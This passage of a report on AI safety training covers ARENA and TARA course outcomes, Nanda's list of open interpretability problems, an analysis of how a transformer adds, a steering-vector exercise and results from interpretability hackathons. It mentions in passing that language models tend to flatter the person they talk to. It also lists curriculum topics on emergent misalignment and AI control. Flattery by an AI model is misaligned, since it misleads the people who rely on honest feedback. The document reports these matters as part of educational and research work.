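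According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 46 people applied, 21 got places and 19 finished. Each participant paid a A$150 deposit, and those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project got back A$165. The organisers did not interview applicants. They said a larger pool would let them be more selective, and considered adding interviews and a coding test.

TARA covered roughly one ARENA day each Saturday. At that rate the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning. Several participants later asked for it. Transformers and interpretability took up five of the 11 taught weeks, which is about as much material as London's single week on those topics but a much larger share of the course. Participants felt least confident about the last of those five weeks, which covered a small transformer trained on moves from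 the board game Othello.

The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each person admitted. That leaves out the organisers' time, because they were volunteers or had other grants, and TARA acknowledged that the true cost was much higher. In its funding application, TARA estimated that flights and housing for a residential course would multiply the budget by five to ten.

TARA has since spread across the Asia-Pacific region. TARA's founder reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people in six cities for the first round of 2026, nearly three times the size of a London class. TARA planned for each teaching assistant to support about 26 participants in two cities, entirely online. For the second round, it aimed to recruit in 12 cities, including Tokyo, Bangalore and Auckland.

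In *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, TARA's programme manager reported that nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA had tracked (60%) found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. TARA had not tracked the other four graduates, so the share among all 19 could be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Some of the nine might have found such positions without TARA.

### What participants said they had learned

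Since its fifth run, ARENA has asked participants to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last. The fourth run's survey mostly used ratings out of seven, taken only at the end. Participants now rate their skill in interpretability in general and in identifying a circuit. ARENA also asks how long they would have needed to reach the same level in each week's material on their own.

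The table collects the results from ARENA's reports on its fifth through eighth runs.

| Run | Participants | Interpretability, before → after | Identifying circuits, before → after | Estimated self-study time for the interpretability week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 3.1 weeks |
| Sixth, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 3.5 weeks |
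| Seventh, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 3.2 weeks |
| Eighth, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 2.4 weeks |

A few of the figures are uncertain. The eighth report gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in its section on that week, possibly because of rounding. The sixth report gives the starting rating as both 3.7 and 3.4. The 3.4 probably came from the fifth report by mistake, because the same passage also repeats the fifth run's starting rating for evaluations. These differences are small compared with the gains.

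Average confidence in identifying circuits also rose by a similar amount in all four runs, from between 4.0 and 4.3 at the start to between 7.9 and 8.7 at the end. Participants had passed a coding test and spent weeks on this material, so they probably learned something. Ratings for interpretability as a whole rose less, perhaps because the course drills circuit-finding and also shows participants how much of the field they don't know.

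However, participants' confidence is not a reliable measure of their skill. Someone who has reproduced the name circuit with hints, a partner and a teaching assistant may wrongly believe they can find a new one. ARENA's survey doesn't test whether participants can find a circuit in an unfamiliar model.

Participants' standards for rating themselves can also change as they learn. Suppose a participant rates herself 5 at the start, realises a week later that she should have said 3, and finishes at 7. Her ratings show a gain of two points, but by her final standard she gained four. Some participants in the sixth run said that they had rated themselves too high at the start and that their ratings therefore understated their progress.

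ARENA responded by asking later participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low and two said too high. These answers make it less likely that shifting standards explain most of the gain, but they are also self-assessments.

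The surveys also have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of ARENA from that of five weeks spent studying the same free notebooks elsewhere. ARENA turns away hundreds of applicants each time and could give the same survey twice, five weeks apart, to those who narrowly missed a place. It would learn more by giving both groups a short, unfamiliar circuit-finding problem.

O'Rourke and McDougall recognised part of this problem in 2023 and wanted to measure success on the open-ended exercises without relying on self-reports. They also wanted to assess capstone projects for depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering skill. ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth runs still rely mainly on surveys.

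### Would they have learned it alone?

The self-study estimates are ARENA's closest substitute for a comparison group. Participants in the eighth run thought that covering the interpretability week's material alone would have taken them 2.4 weeks, down from 3.2 and 3.5 weeks in the two runs before. The drop probably isn't due to AI coding assistants, which have made it easier to learn from a notebook without a teacher, because they should have reduced the estimates for other topics too. Between the seventh and eighth runs, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 3.3 weeks, and the one for neural network basics rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

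Another possible reason is that participants got less far. Some in the eighth run said that they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material. Participants were asked how long it would take to reach *the same* level, so those who had covered less would need less time. Their lower final ratings fit this explanation, but the two groups also had different backgrounds, and nobody in either group had tried the alternative they were estimating.

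The question also assumes that people studying alone would finish. One participant in the eighth run said that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and that learning faster mattered less. TARA asked its 19 graduates to estimate their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum independently. The average was 41.8%, and nine of them answered 30% or lower. These are guesses too, from people who had chosen a course with a deposit and weekly meetings, but they suggest that many of these learners would not have finished with only the free notebooks.

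### What ARENA added in 2026

After the seventh run, ARENA completed what it called its biggest expansion of the material so far. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that each take a day or two. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that question and test other models to uncover problems. The other three cover explaining why a model misbehaved, interpreting models that reason at length before answering, and finding the steps in their reasoning that most affect the answer.

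The interpretability chapter gained exercises on three methods:

- Linear probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, had been on the week's list of topics since at least 2024, but now have new material.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Attribution graphs are diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt.

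ARENA also added material on reinforcement learning with answers a program can check, and on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users.

The course stayed at five weeks, so all of this has to fit into the same time. In autumn 2025, participants who found the course too short often suggested spending two weeks on interpretability. In 2026, several participants found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and one asked whether the subject should get less emphasis because the industry's priorities were changing.

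That was one person out of 26, and interpretability was still the most popular part of the course, with nine votes to eight for reinforcement learning. But it had received 15 of 29 votes in the previous run. The new topics participants requested most often were programming with AI agents, attacking models to find weaknesses, supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check, and more on AI control. ARENA said it was considering how to improve the interpretability week, but did not commit to shortening it.

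## How did the list of 200 problems lead beginners from exercises to research?

After finishing ARENA's exercises, which have published answers, people could turn to Nanda's list for questions that, as far as he knew, nobody had answered. Nanda wrote the sequence, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to begin. It opens with a guide to getting started and an introduction, followed by a post on each of nine areas. Each post links to papers and code and stars the problems that excited him most.

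### Nine areas and four grades

Nanda graded the problems by difficulty, and warned that the time estimates were very rough:

- **A:** a good first problem, taking a few days to two weeks for someone who has learned the basics.
- **B:** within a beginner's reach, but likely to take several weeks or more.
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and big enough for an internship of two or three months.
- **D:** ambitious, but only a rough idea, so the researcher first has to work out what the project is.

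*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a searchable copy of the list in the online document tool Coda, has 339 rows, more than the 200 in the list's title. It gives each problem a single difficulty grade, although Nanda often gave a range such as B–C. There are 64 As, 169 Bs, 91 Cs and 15 Ds. The As and Bs, about seven in ten problems, were supposed to suit beginners.

| Area | Problems | Graded A or B | Example |
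|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 22 | Work out what one neuron does in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 25 | Explain how a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 21 | Explain how a small transformer sorts a list |
| Superposition | 45 | 21 | Change the nonlinear function in a toy model and see what happens |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 29 | Test whether fine-tuning makes a model worse on its original training text |
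| Techniques and tools | 59 | 43 | Find cases where ablation misleads |
| Image models | 18 | 8 | Try activation patching on an image classifier |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 7 | Interpret a small agent trained on a grid world |
| Learned features | 63 | 57 | Find neurons that respond to LaTeX commands |

The areas on image models and reinforcement learning have no A problems. The area on learned features has 25, more than any other, and many of them need little code. The reader browses Neuroscope, a website Nanda built to show which texts most strongly activate each neuron, and looks for a pattern.

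Nanda thought that people overestimated what they needed to know before trying research, but that learning to do it well was hard without a mentor. He advised readers to pick a problem they found exciting and to be content if all they got out of it was practice.

Some of the problems gave beginners little guidance. One reader loaded a one-layer model to try the first problem on the list, reverse-engineering a neuron, and told Nanda they felt lost. Unlike the notebook on indirect object identification, the problem didn't come with a specific behaviour or a measure of success. Nanda suggested running the model on a lot of text and looking for tokens it predicted much better than a model without MLP layers did. Once the reader had found something the model could do reliably, the methods from the notebook would apply.

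### Turning one line into an experiment

The addition problem was easier to start on because the task was fixed in advance. In his introduction to the list, Nanda asked whether anyone could reverse-engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. He also asked whether its algorithm resembled the one he had found for modular addition, which uses rotations around a circle. This is problem 3.8 in the list, rated B and starred. Nanda suggested a variation in which the model reads and writes the units digit first, since each digit of a sum depends on the digits to its right.

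He had also noticed that such a model's loss on each of the answer's six digits falls suddenly at its own point in training, in an order that varies from one run to the next. The total loss is the sum of these six parts.

Philip Quirke's *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), written for one of Apart's weekend hackathons, proposed an explanation. Nanda's tips for algorithmic problems include thinking about how you would solve the task if you were choosing the model's weights yourself. Quirke did much the same, and broke column addition into three simple jobs:

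1. Add the two digits in a column and ignore any carry, so that 5 + 6 gives 1.
2. Check whether the two digits add up to ten or more, which forces a carry into the next column.
3. Check whether they add up to exactly nine, in which case a carry coming in from the right will pass straight through.

Each job is worth a different amount, which can be worked out by counting. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more and 10 add up to nine. If a column receives a carry with probability *c*, it therefore passes one on with probability

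0.45 + 0.1*c*

The units column never receives a carry, so the columns to its left receive one with probability 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and so on, approaching one half. A model that has learned only the first job gets about half of the digits in those columns right. Using the carries from the neighbouring column brings it to about 95%. To get the last 5% or so right, it must learn the third job as well. Quirke predicted that a model would usually learn to add before it learned to carry, and that it would learn the rare case last.

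He then designed inputs to test this. In 33333 + 88888 every column produces a carry, while in 22222 + 44944 only the middle one does. He proposed finding the neurons that respond most strongly to such sums, setting them to zero, and checking whether the carry disappears. He ran none of these experiments because, he said, he lacked time and knew too little about TransformerLens and how to analyze neural networks. ARENA's exercises teach most of the coding he lacked.

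### What the model turned out to do

Quirke carried on with the problem after the hackathon. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions and analysed it in detail. Its input looks like this:

```
positions 0 to 4    (first number):   5 4 3 2 1
position 5          (plus sign):      +
positions 6 to 10   (second number):  7 7 7 7 9
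position 11         (equals sign):    =
positions 12 to 17  (answer):         1 3 2 1 0 0
```

The output at position 11 predicts the first digit of the answer, and the output at position 16 predicts the last. The model has to produce the most significant digits first, so it can't work from right to left as a person does on paper.

Their first step was one a beginner could repeat without examining the model's internals. They sorted the questions into three groups, according to whether a column received no carry, received one directly from its neighbour, or received one that had passed through a column whose digits summed to nine. They then plotted each group's loss during training. For the middle digits, the loss fell first on questions without a carry, then on those with a direct carry. The third group's loss was noisy, and for some of its questions it stayed high.

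Next they looked at the attention patterns. They tried models with two, three and four heads and chose three because the patterns were the clearest. Replacing the residual stream at positions 0 to 10 with its average made no difference to the answers, so the model does all of its useful work in the six steps from the equals sign onwards. In each of those steps the three heads attend to neighbouring columns. To find the thousands digit, for example:

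- one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries, which has ten possible results;
- another checks whether the hundreds digits force a carry, add up to nine, or do neither;
- the third checks whether the tens digits force a carry.

The MLP layer then has 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to handle, and Quirke and Barez believe it has memorised the right digit for each. They did not test this, but they did test the heads by ablation. On questions without carries, averaging out either of the two carry heads raised the loss from 0.05 to only 0.08, while averaging out the adding head raised it to 3.7. Guessing evenly among ten digits would give a loss of about 2.3, so without the adding head the model was assigning high probability to wrong digits.

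This account predicts that the model will fail when a carry has to pass through two columns whose digits add up to nine. The model handles 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through only one such column. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds to reach the thousands. The heads working on the thousands digit attend no further right than the tens, so they miss the carry from the units, and the rule gives 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez found that the model did have a high loss on such sums. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), a follow-up, gives the more extreme example of 77778 + 22222, in which the carry passes through four such columns.

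Two nines with a carry behind them affect any given digit in only about one question in 200, so a test on random sums could easily miss the problem. Understanding the mechanism showed where to look for errors, which is a large part of what people hope interpretability will do in bigger models.

As for Nanda's other question, nothing in Quirke and Barez's account involves rotations. But they established what each head computes in more detail than how its weights compute it. The adding head adds modulo ten, so it could conceivably use a small version of Nanda's circle.

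The hackathon report identified the right subtasks, but Quirke had planned to look for them in neurons, and later experiments found them in attention heads. The rest of his scheme survived almost unchanged, although turning a weekend's hypothesis into a paper took months and the help of a co-author. Addition also returned as an exercise, the September 2023 puzzle in McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*.

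### Counting the problems that people took up

Jay Bailey, one of the list's early readers, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so he made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. Another volunteer, Kunvar, made the Coda version, which has filters and a column for people seeking collaborators. Both have one column for finished posts, papers or other documents and another for work in progress. Anyone who wants to add an entry leaves a comment, and a maintainer approves it.

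A small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), opened in July 2023. It was to settle on the share of problems with work dating from before 2025. When it opened, only 12 of the 339 problems (3.5%) had existing work listed. At one point traders put the final share at 23%, or about 78 problems.

By September 2025, the spreadsheet had clear entries for existing work on 18 of the first 98 problems alone. Two more rows are ambiguous, because it isn't obvious whether the entry describes finished work or an intention. The total had therefore risen by at least six since the market opened. The share among these 98 problems, 18%, is a poor guide to the other 241, because the first 98 include all the algorithmic tasks, which were unusually popular:

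| Area | Problems counted | With existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 10 |
| Superposition (first four problems only) | 4 | 2 |

The easiest problems were also more likely to attract work. Of the 13 problems that Nanda graded simply A, seven have existing work, or nine if the ambiguous rows are counted. Of the other 85, only 11 do. Beginners seem to have taken his advice to start with something easy, and to have preferred tasks with a known right answer. But he wrote that algorithmic tasks, though good practice, excited him less than several other areas, while reverse-engineering neurons in tiny language models excited him a great deal. Nobody had entered a finished piece of work in that area, and many readers may have got lost there, as one did on its first problem.

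These counts probably miss a lot of work, because people had to know the spreadsheet existed and take the trouble to comment on it. Two of the listed problems are whether backup heads follow a general pattern and what negative name movers do outside the name task. Both rows are blank, although Rushing and Nanda's paper on self-repair and McDougall's on copy suppression bear directly on them. If papers by some of the field's best-known researchers weren't entered, a student's half-finished notebook was even less likely to be. Such notebooks may be most of what the list produced, since Nanda had told readers to treat a first project as practice. A single row can also cover many attempts. Everyone who tackled McDougall's sorting puzzle was working on something very close to problem 3.1, but together they would fill at most one cell.

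Some entries make the list look more successful than it was. Work listed under "Existing work" isn't necessarily a solution, and one contributor describes a linked project as only a partial one. Quirke's account of addition appears in two rows, including one about how larger language models add, a question that a one-layer model trained only on addition can't settle. Some researchers whose papers are linked may never have looked at the list. The spreadsheet therefore shows roughly which problems attracted work, but not how many people the list brought into research.

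The entries for work in progress give a little more detail about who used the list. One person planned to work on bracket-closing for a BlueDot course project, and another chose a problem about the Othello model for a bachelor's thesis. People kept volunteering after Nanda stopped recommending the list in July 2024, and at least five of the dated entries among the first 98 problems are from after that. One of them, from April 2025, is for five-digit addition, a problem for which the spreadsheet had linked to an explanation 18 months earlier.

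### Retirement, and Apollo's alternative

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the top of the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, he said it was missing sparse autoencoders, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day.

The list covered the difficulty that sparse autoencoders were meant to address. Its 45 problems on superposition include several about neurons that respond to unrelated things, and one about whether a model with a vastly wider MLP layer would stop having such neurons. In 2022, sparse autoencoders were not yet in common use for this. Many of the A problems involved cataloguing single neurons, which became a less obvious choice for a two-week project once sparse autoencoders were widely used.

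Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list of projects that summer. Its interpretability team had just finished several projects and had more ideas than it could pursue. The team wrote that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier of research. A commenter strongly agreed, and this was evidently Nanda, since he said he took no offence.

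By far the longest part of Apollo's list is about sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can show how one set of features produces another. One proposal is to use transcoders to explain the name task again, to a higher standard of evidence. Another is to build a public benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders. A third is to train sparse autoencoders on every layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, and label every feature they find. The list also has sections on theory, engineering and the philosophy of explanation.

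Apollo asked, for example, whether sparse autoencoders learn features in opposite pairs. A feature in a sparse autoencoder can be active or inactive, but it can't be negative. If a model stores a scale such as hot to cold along a single line, the autoencoder needs one feature for each end, and the two should point in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity would then be close to −1, the value for exact opposites, whereas features pointing the same way have a similarity of 1. A commenter checked an autoencoder with about 256,000 features, trained on activations from GPT-4. Only 286 features (about 0.1%) had a partner with a similarity below −0.9, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7, so near-opposite pairs were rare, at least in that autoencoder.

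The commenter already had the autoencoder and knew how to run the check, whereas a newcomer would have had to find or train one first. Apollo named the person who suggested each idea and invited readers to get in touch, but it gave no difficulty grades or time estimates, and some of the theoretical projects assume familiarity with specialised mathematics. Its list was a good replacement for people who could already do research and wanted a current topic, but much less useful to someone who had just finished the induction exercise. The projects didn't require enormous models, though. Apollo suggested training transcoders on GPT-2 and trying to understand, from start to finish, a model trained only on simple children's stories.

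### What Nanda told beginners in 2022 and in 2025

In his first guide, from December 2022, Nanda advises learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models. He recommends that they train a small image classifier, learn how a transformer works, and go through McDougall's tutorials until they understand about 80% of the solutions. They can then replicate a paper and extend it, read more widely, or choose a problem from the list.

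Nanda recommended that people who chose a problem start by editing one of his demonstration notebooks. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) run in a free Google Colab notebook. He considered models above six or seven billion parameters not worth the effort at all. He advised people who couldn't decide on a problem to pick five and try each for a day or two. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for an Apart hackathon, fits this process into a weekend. It tells readers to watch a video, skim the TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into Colab and pick a problem.

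He also warned that beginners often invent an elaborate explanation for something simple. A model that completes a phrase may only have memorised which word tends to follow another, or may be using induction. He advised readers to rule out these explanations first, and to make small changes to the prompt to see which changes break the behaviour.

When Nanda updated his guidance in September 2025, he wanted people to start research sooner. He allows at most a month (about 200 working hours) for learning the basics. For the next two to four weeks, the learner does a series of throwaway projects of one to five days each, and spends at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. The learner then moves on to longer projects, in sprints of one or two weeks, and should drop a project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising.

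The techniques have changed as well. Activation patching is still essential, and so is looking at the texts that most activate a neuron or feature. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are now essential too, though learners only need to know how to use an autoencoder, not train one. Direct logit attribution, the first technique learners use on the name circuit, is now optional. GPT-2 Small is still good enough for practice, but for projects Nanda suggests newer open models such as Qwen3, which comes in many sizes and can work with or without visible reasoning.

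The biggest addition is help from language models. Nanda recommends giving the model the relevant paper or source code so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. He also suggests that learners check their understanding by explaining a technique to the model and asking for criticism. Because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to, he advises pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. He thinks anyone who doesn't use language models as a core part of coding is making a mistake, and credits them with much of the rapid improvement of the people he mentors.

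He gave beginners a long list of questions in 2022, but his 2025 advice is not to worry about choosing a good one at first. They can extend an existing paper slightly or get an idea from a mentor, and practise choosing later, for example by spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas. This advice is less likely to go out of date than a list of problems, but it leaves more work for learners without a mentor.

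Nanda had also become wary of research fads. In the 2025 guide he describes small improvements to sparse autoencoders as a fad that was ending, and admits that he took part in it. He still recommends sparse autoencoders as a tool, particularly when a researcher doesn't know what to look for. Many projects on Apollo's list were about improving them, so parts of that list were out of date in little more than a year. Nanda no longer hoped to reduce a whole model to something a person could understand, and wanted more work on high-level behaviour and on models that reason before answering.

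### Making GPT-2 happier

One exercise in the 2025 guide shows how far the starting point had moved from circuits. The learner finds a direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that makes its writing more cheerful, without working out which heads or neurons are responsible. A list of numbers used in this way is called a steering vector. The steps are:

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
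2. Run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and store the residual stream at a middle layer. Leave out the first token of each prompt, where the activations are often unusually large and would distort the average.
3. Average the stored activations over the happy prompts, do the same for the sad ones, and subtract: *v* = happy average − sad average. In GPT-2 Small, *v* is a list of 768 numbers.
4. Give GPT-2 Small a new, neutral prompt, and add a multiple of *v* to the residual stream while it writes a continuation.
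5. Ask a language model to rate how happy each continuation is, and see whether the ratings rise.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with a happy average of (5, 9) and a sad average of (1, 9). Then *v* would be (4, 0). The second number, which might reflect that all the prompts are in English, cancels out.

Step 4 takes a few lines with TransformerLens, once the learner has computed `v` and chosen a multiplier, `alpha`:

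```
def steer(resid, hook):
    return resid + alpha * v

place = "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"
with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(place, steer)]):
    print(model.generate("This morning I", max_new_tokens=30))
```

This adds the vector after six of the model's 12 layers. Nanda stresses that learners should try many values of `alpha`, because the results depend heavily on it. A value that is too small has no noticeable effect, while one that is too large is likely to make the text incoherent. A rater might still give a high score to an incoherent string of cheerful words, so it helps to read the continuations as well as plot the scores.

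A rise in the ratings can still be misleading. If most of the happy prompts are about weddings and most of the sad ones are about hospitals, *v* may contain a direction for weddings, and the model will seem happier because it is writing about weddings. Writing a happy and a sad version of each situation makes this less likely. The learner can also try a random vector of the same length as *v*, to check that the effect depends on *v*'s direction, and shuffle the continuations so that the rater can't tell which ones were steered.

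With those checks, the exercise is a small but complete experiment that someone could finish in a day. Changing the emotion, the layer or the model makes it a new experiment. Success would show that adding *v* is enough to change the tone of the text. To test whether GPT-2 uses the same direction without steering, the learner could remove that direction from the residual stream while the model continues a happy prompt, and see whether the text becomes less cheerful.

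## What did the weekend hackathons produce?

Like Quirke's account of addition, some other weekend projects became papers. Apart Research held its first interpretability hackathon in November 2022, and at least two of the 25 entries led to papers within about six months. Most of the other entries were practice for the people who wrote them, and some of those people returned in January 2023 with better work.

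### From Friday evening to Sunday afternoon

The November event opened at 6 p.m. Central European Time on a Friday. Nanda gave an introductory talk of about 90 minutes on studying transformers with EasyTransformer, as his library was then called. Participants formed teams of one to six and started work at 7:30. They had until 2 p.m. on Sunday, 42 and a half hours later, to hand in a short report as a PDF. The award ceremony followed at 6 that evening.

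Few people worked for most of that time. At Apart's previous hackathon, participants spent an average of 17 hours on their projects, and some spent only a few. Apart provided starter notebooks so that teams wouldn't spend the weekend setting up software, and it welcomed people who couldn't code. Participants could join online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta.

About 70 of the 147 people who signed up submitted something. Participants rated one another's entries on interpretability, novelty, generality, reproducibility and relevance to safety. Entries received fewer than nine sets of ratings on average, so the ranks are rough. Nanda and Kran chose the winners, and Apart gave out $2,200 in prizes.

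Apart surveyed participants afterwards and received 28 replies. Their average stated chance of working on interpretability had risen from 52.5% to 60%. This is very weak evidence that the hackathon changed anyone's career, though the survey is reasonable evidence that those who replied had a good time. Three respondents who each went from 20% to 90% could account for the whole rise. The people who replied were probably also the ones who had enjoyed the weekend most, and if the other 42 or so submitters hadn't changed their minds, the average rise across everyone would be only three points. The 52.5% average beforehand also suggests that many respondents were already leaning towards the field.

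### Finding the text that activates a neuron

Alex Foote's winning entry made it easier to read the texts that most activate a neuron and guess what they have in common. These texts can be long, and most of their words are irrelevant. Foote's program extracts the core sentence and deletes words as long as the neuron still responds about as strongly. It then replaces each remaining word with likely alternatives to find which changes stop the neuron from responding. The alternatives come from BERT, a Google language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

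One example is a neuron in an eight-layer model that responds to the markup for a figure in some journal articles. Replacing the figure's code with the word "thumb" lowered the neuron's activation from 2.90 to 0.02. Deleting the punctuation just before the code lowered it to 0.04.

Nanda called the project "really awesome" but pointed out a basic mistake. In a GPT-style model, a neuron's activation at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so deleting or replacing words after the token where the neuron fires can't show what made it fire. Several of Foote's variations differ only in their last few characters, and all have an activation of 2.90, probably because the neuron had fired before those characters.

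Nanda offered to help develop the idea, and five months later Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, presented a corrected version built on TransformerLens. The program finds the token with the highest activation and discards the sentences after it. It also removes everything before that token, then restores the earlier tokens one by one until the activation is at least half its original value. Next, it hides each remaining token in turn and calculates the token's importance:

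importance = 1 − (activation with the token hidden / normal activation)

A drop in activation from 2.90 to 0.04 would give an importance of about 0.99. The program keeps tokens that score above 0.75, tries BERT's substitutes, and combines the results into a graph of the contexts in which the neuron fires.

Researchers can test such a graph by using it to predict where the neuron will fire in new text. Foote and Nanda's team tried this on 50 random neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. In the first layer, the graphs predicted 85% of the real firings, and 74% of their predictions were correct. In the last layer, those figures fell to 67% and 45%. Later neurons tend to respond to more abstract ideas, which a graph of exact tokens can't capture well. The test was also fairly generous, because it used only passages from the 20 that activated each neuron most. A longer paper, *Neuron to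 Graph* (2023), proposed searching and comparing the graphs automatically, so researchers wouldn't have to inspect every neuron by hand.

### When every mention of the Louvre leads to Rome

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier's team tested ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer. If *W* is the old weight matrix and *x* is the layer's input, the new output is

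*Wx* + *u*(*v* · *x*)

where ROME chooses *v* to pick out the subject of the fact, such as the Louvre, and *u* to produce the new answer, such as Rome.

The team found that an edit didn't carry over to facts that should follow from it. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, the model still didn't place it in Italy. But the edit also affected unrelated facts, a problem the team called "loud facts". When given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome". This might happen because the extra term in the formula depends on whether the subject appears, not on which fact about the subject is needed.

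ROME's inventors had tested it for side effects, but only with questions that didn't mention the edited subject. Nanda thought the team had found a clever, minimal example of what that test missed. His reservations were about model editing itself. He thought it was much easier to make a model give one new answer than to change a fact without damaging anything else.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) turned the example into a benchmark. Suppose an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The original test, CounterFact, checks whether the model still gives French a higher probability than English as Montesquieu's native language. The new version, CounterFact+, repeats this check with the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." inserted before the prompt.

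The table shows how often GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, still preferred the right answer.

| Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers | 82% | 40% | 42 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |

The first row is a control. The inserted sentence misleads even an unedited model, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent words, so only about 26 of ROME's 46 points are due to the edit. Fine-tuning does no better than the other two methods on the old test but does best on the new one. However, the researchers note that its edits are less likely to hold when someone rephrases the question.

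They also wanted to detect changes to words other than the two answers. Mentioning the Louvre after the edit raises the score for "Vatican", for example, which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would miss. Their second measure therefore compares the probabilities of every token *w* before the edit, P(*w*), and after it, P\*(*w*):

sum over all *w* of P(*w*) × ln(P(*w*) / P\*(*w*))

The result is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. For ROME on GPT-J, it was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact.

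*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) later confirmed the side effect. It reports that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the model wrongly gave the edited answer more than half the time when a question mentioned the edited subject but asked about something else. It attributes many of these errors to later tokens attending too strongly to the edited subject.

Measuring side effects is still difficult. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined 2,000 questions from another widely used benchmark. Before any editing, a Llama 3 model's answers matched the benchmark's on only about a third of them. On the rest, a wrong answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit did any damage.

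### Backup heads and Connect Four

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied the backup heads that take over when the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are removed. They disabled heads in several ways and found that similar backups took over each time. When they removed the backups too, other heads took over, which Nanda found hilarious and fascinating. He wanted to know why the backups respond, and suggested replacing a removed head's output with its average over sentences with different names.

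Their result bears on why removing the name movers did about twice as much damage in Gong and colleagues' experiment as in Wang and colleagues'. If backups behave much the same under any ablation, the difference in method is less likely to explain the gap, though the backups could still differ enough to produce it. Rushing and Nanda studied this kind of repair in other models and found it noisy as well as incomplete.

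The fourth winning team trained a neural network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved the game, and simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, so the team could look for those rules inside the network. They used TCAV, a method that finds a direction in the activations corresponding to a concept and measures how much the network's output depends on it. The team reported that they detected both simple and complex concepts, and that this helped them play better against the network. Nanda praised the idea but thought they hadn't made much progress, and suspected that TCAV was just hard and messy to apply.

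### How many entries used Nanda's library?

Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists the entries but not the software they used, so only a rough count of those that used EasyTransformer is possible. At least six of the 25 entries were on systems the library wasn't designed for: the Connect Four network, image classifiers, quantum-inspired networks, an agent that plays Atari games, the speech recogniser Whisper, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose activations were not public. At most 19 entries could therefore have made much use of it.

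Seven entries look like natural uses of the library, including Foote's, the one on backup heads, poppingtonic's induction test, and a study of indirect object identification in a separately trained copy of GPT-2 Small. But a close match in subject doesn't prove that a team used it.

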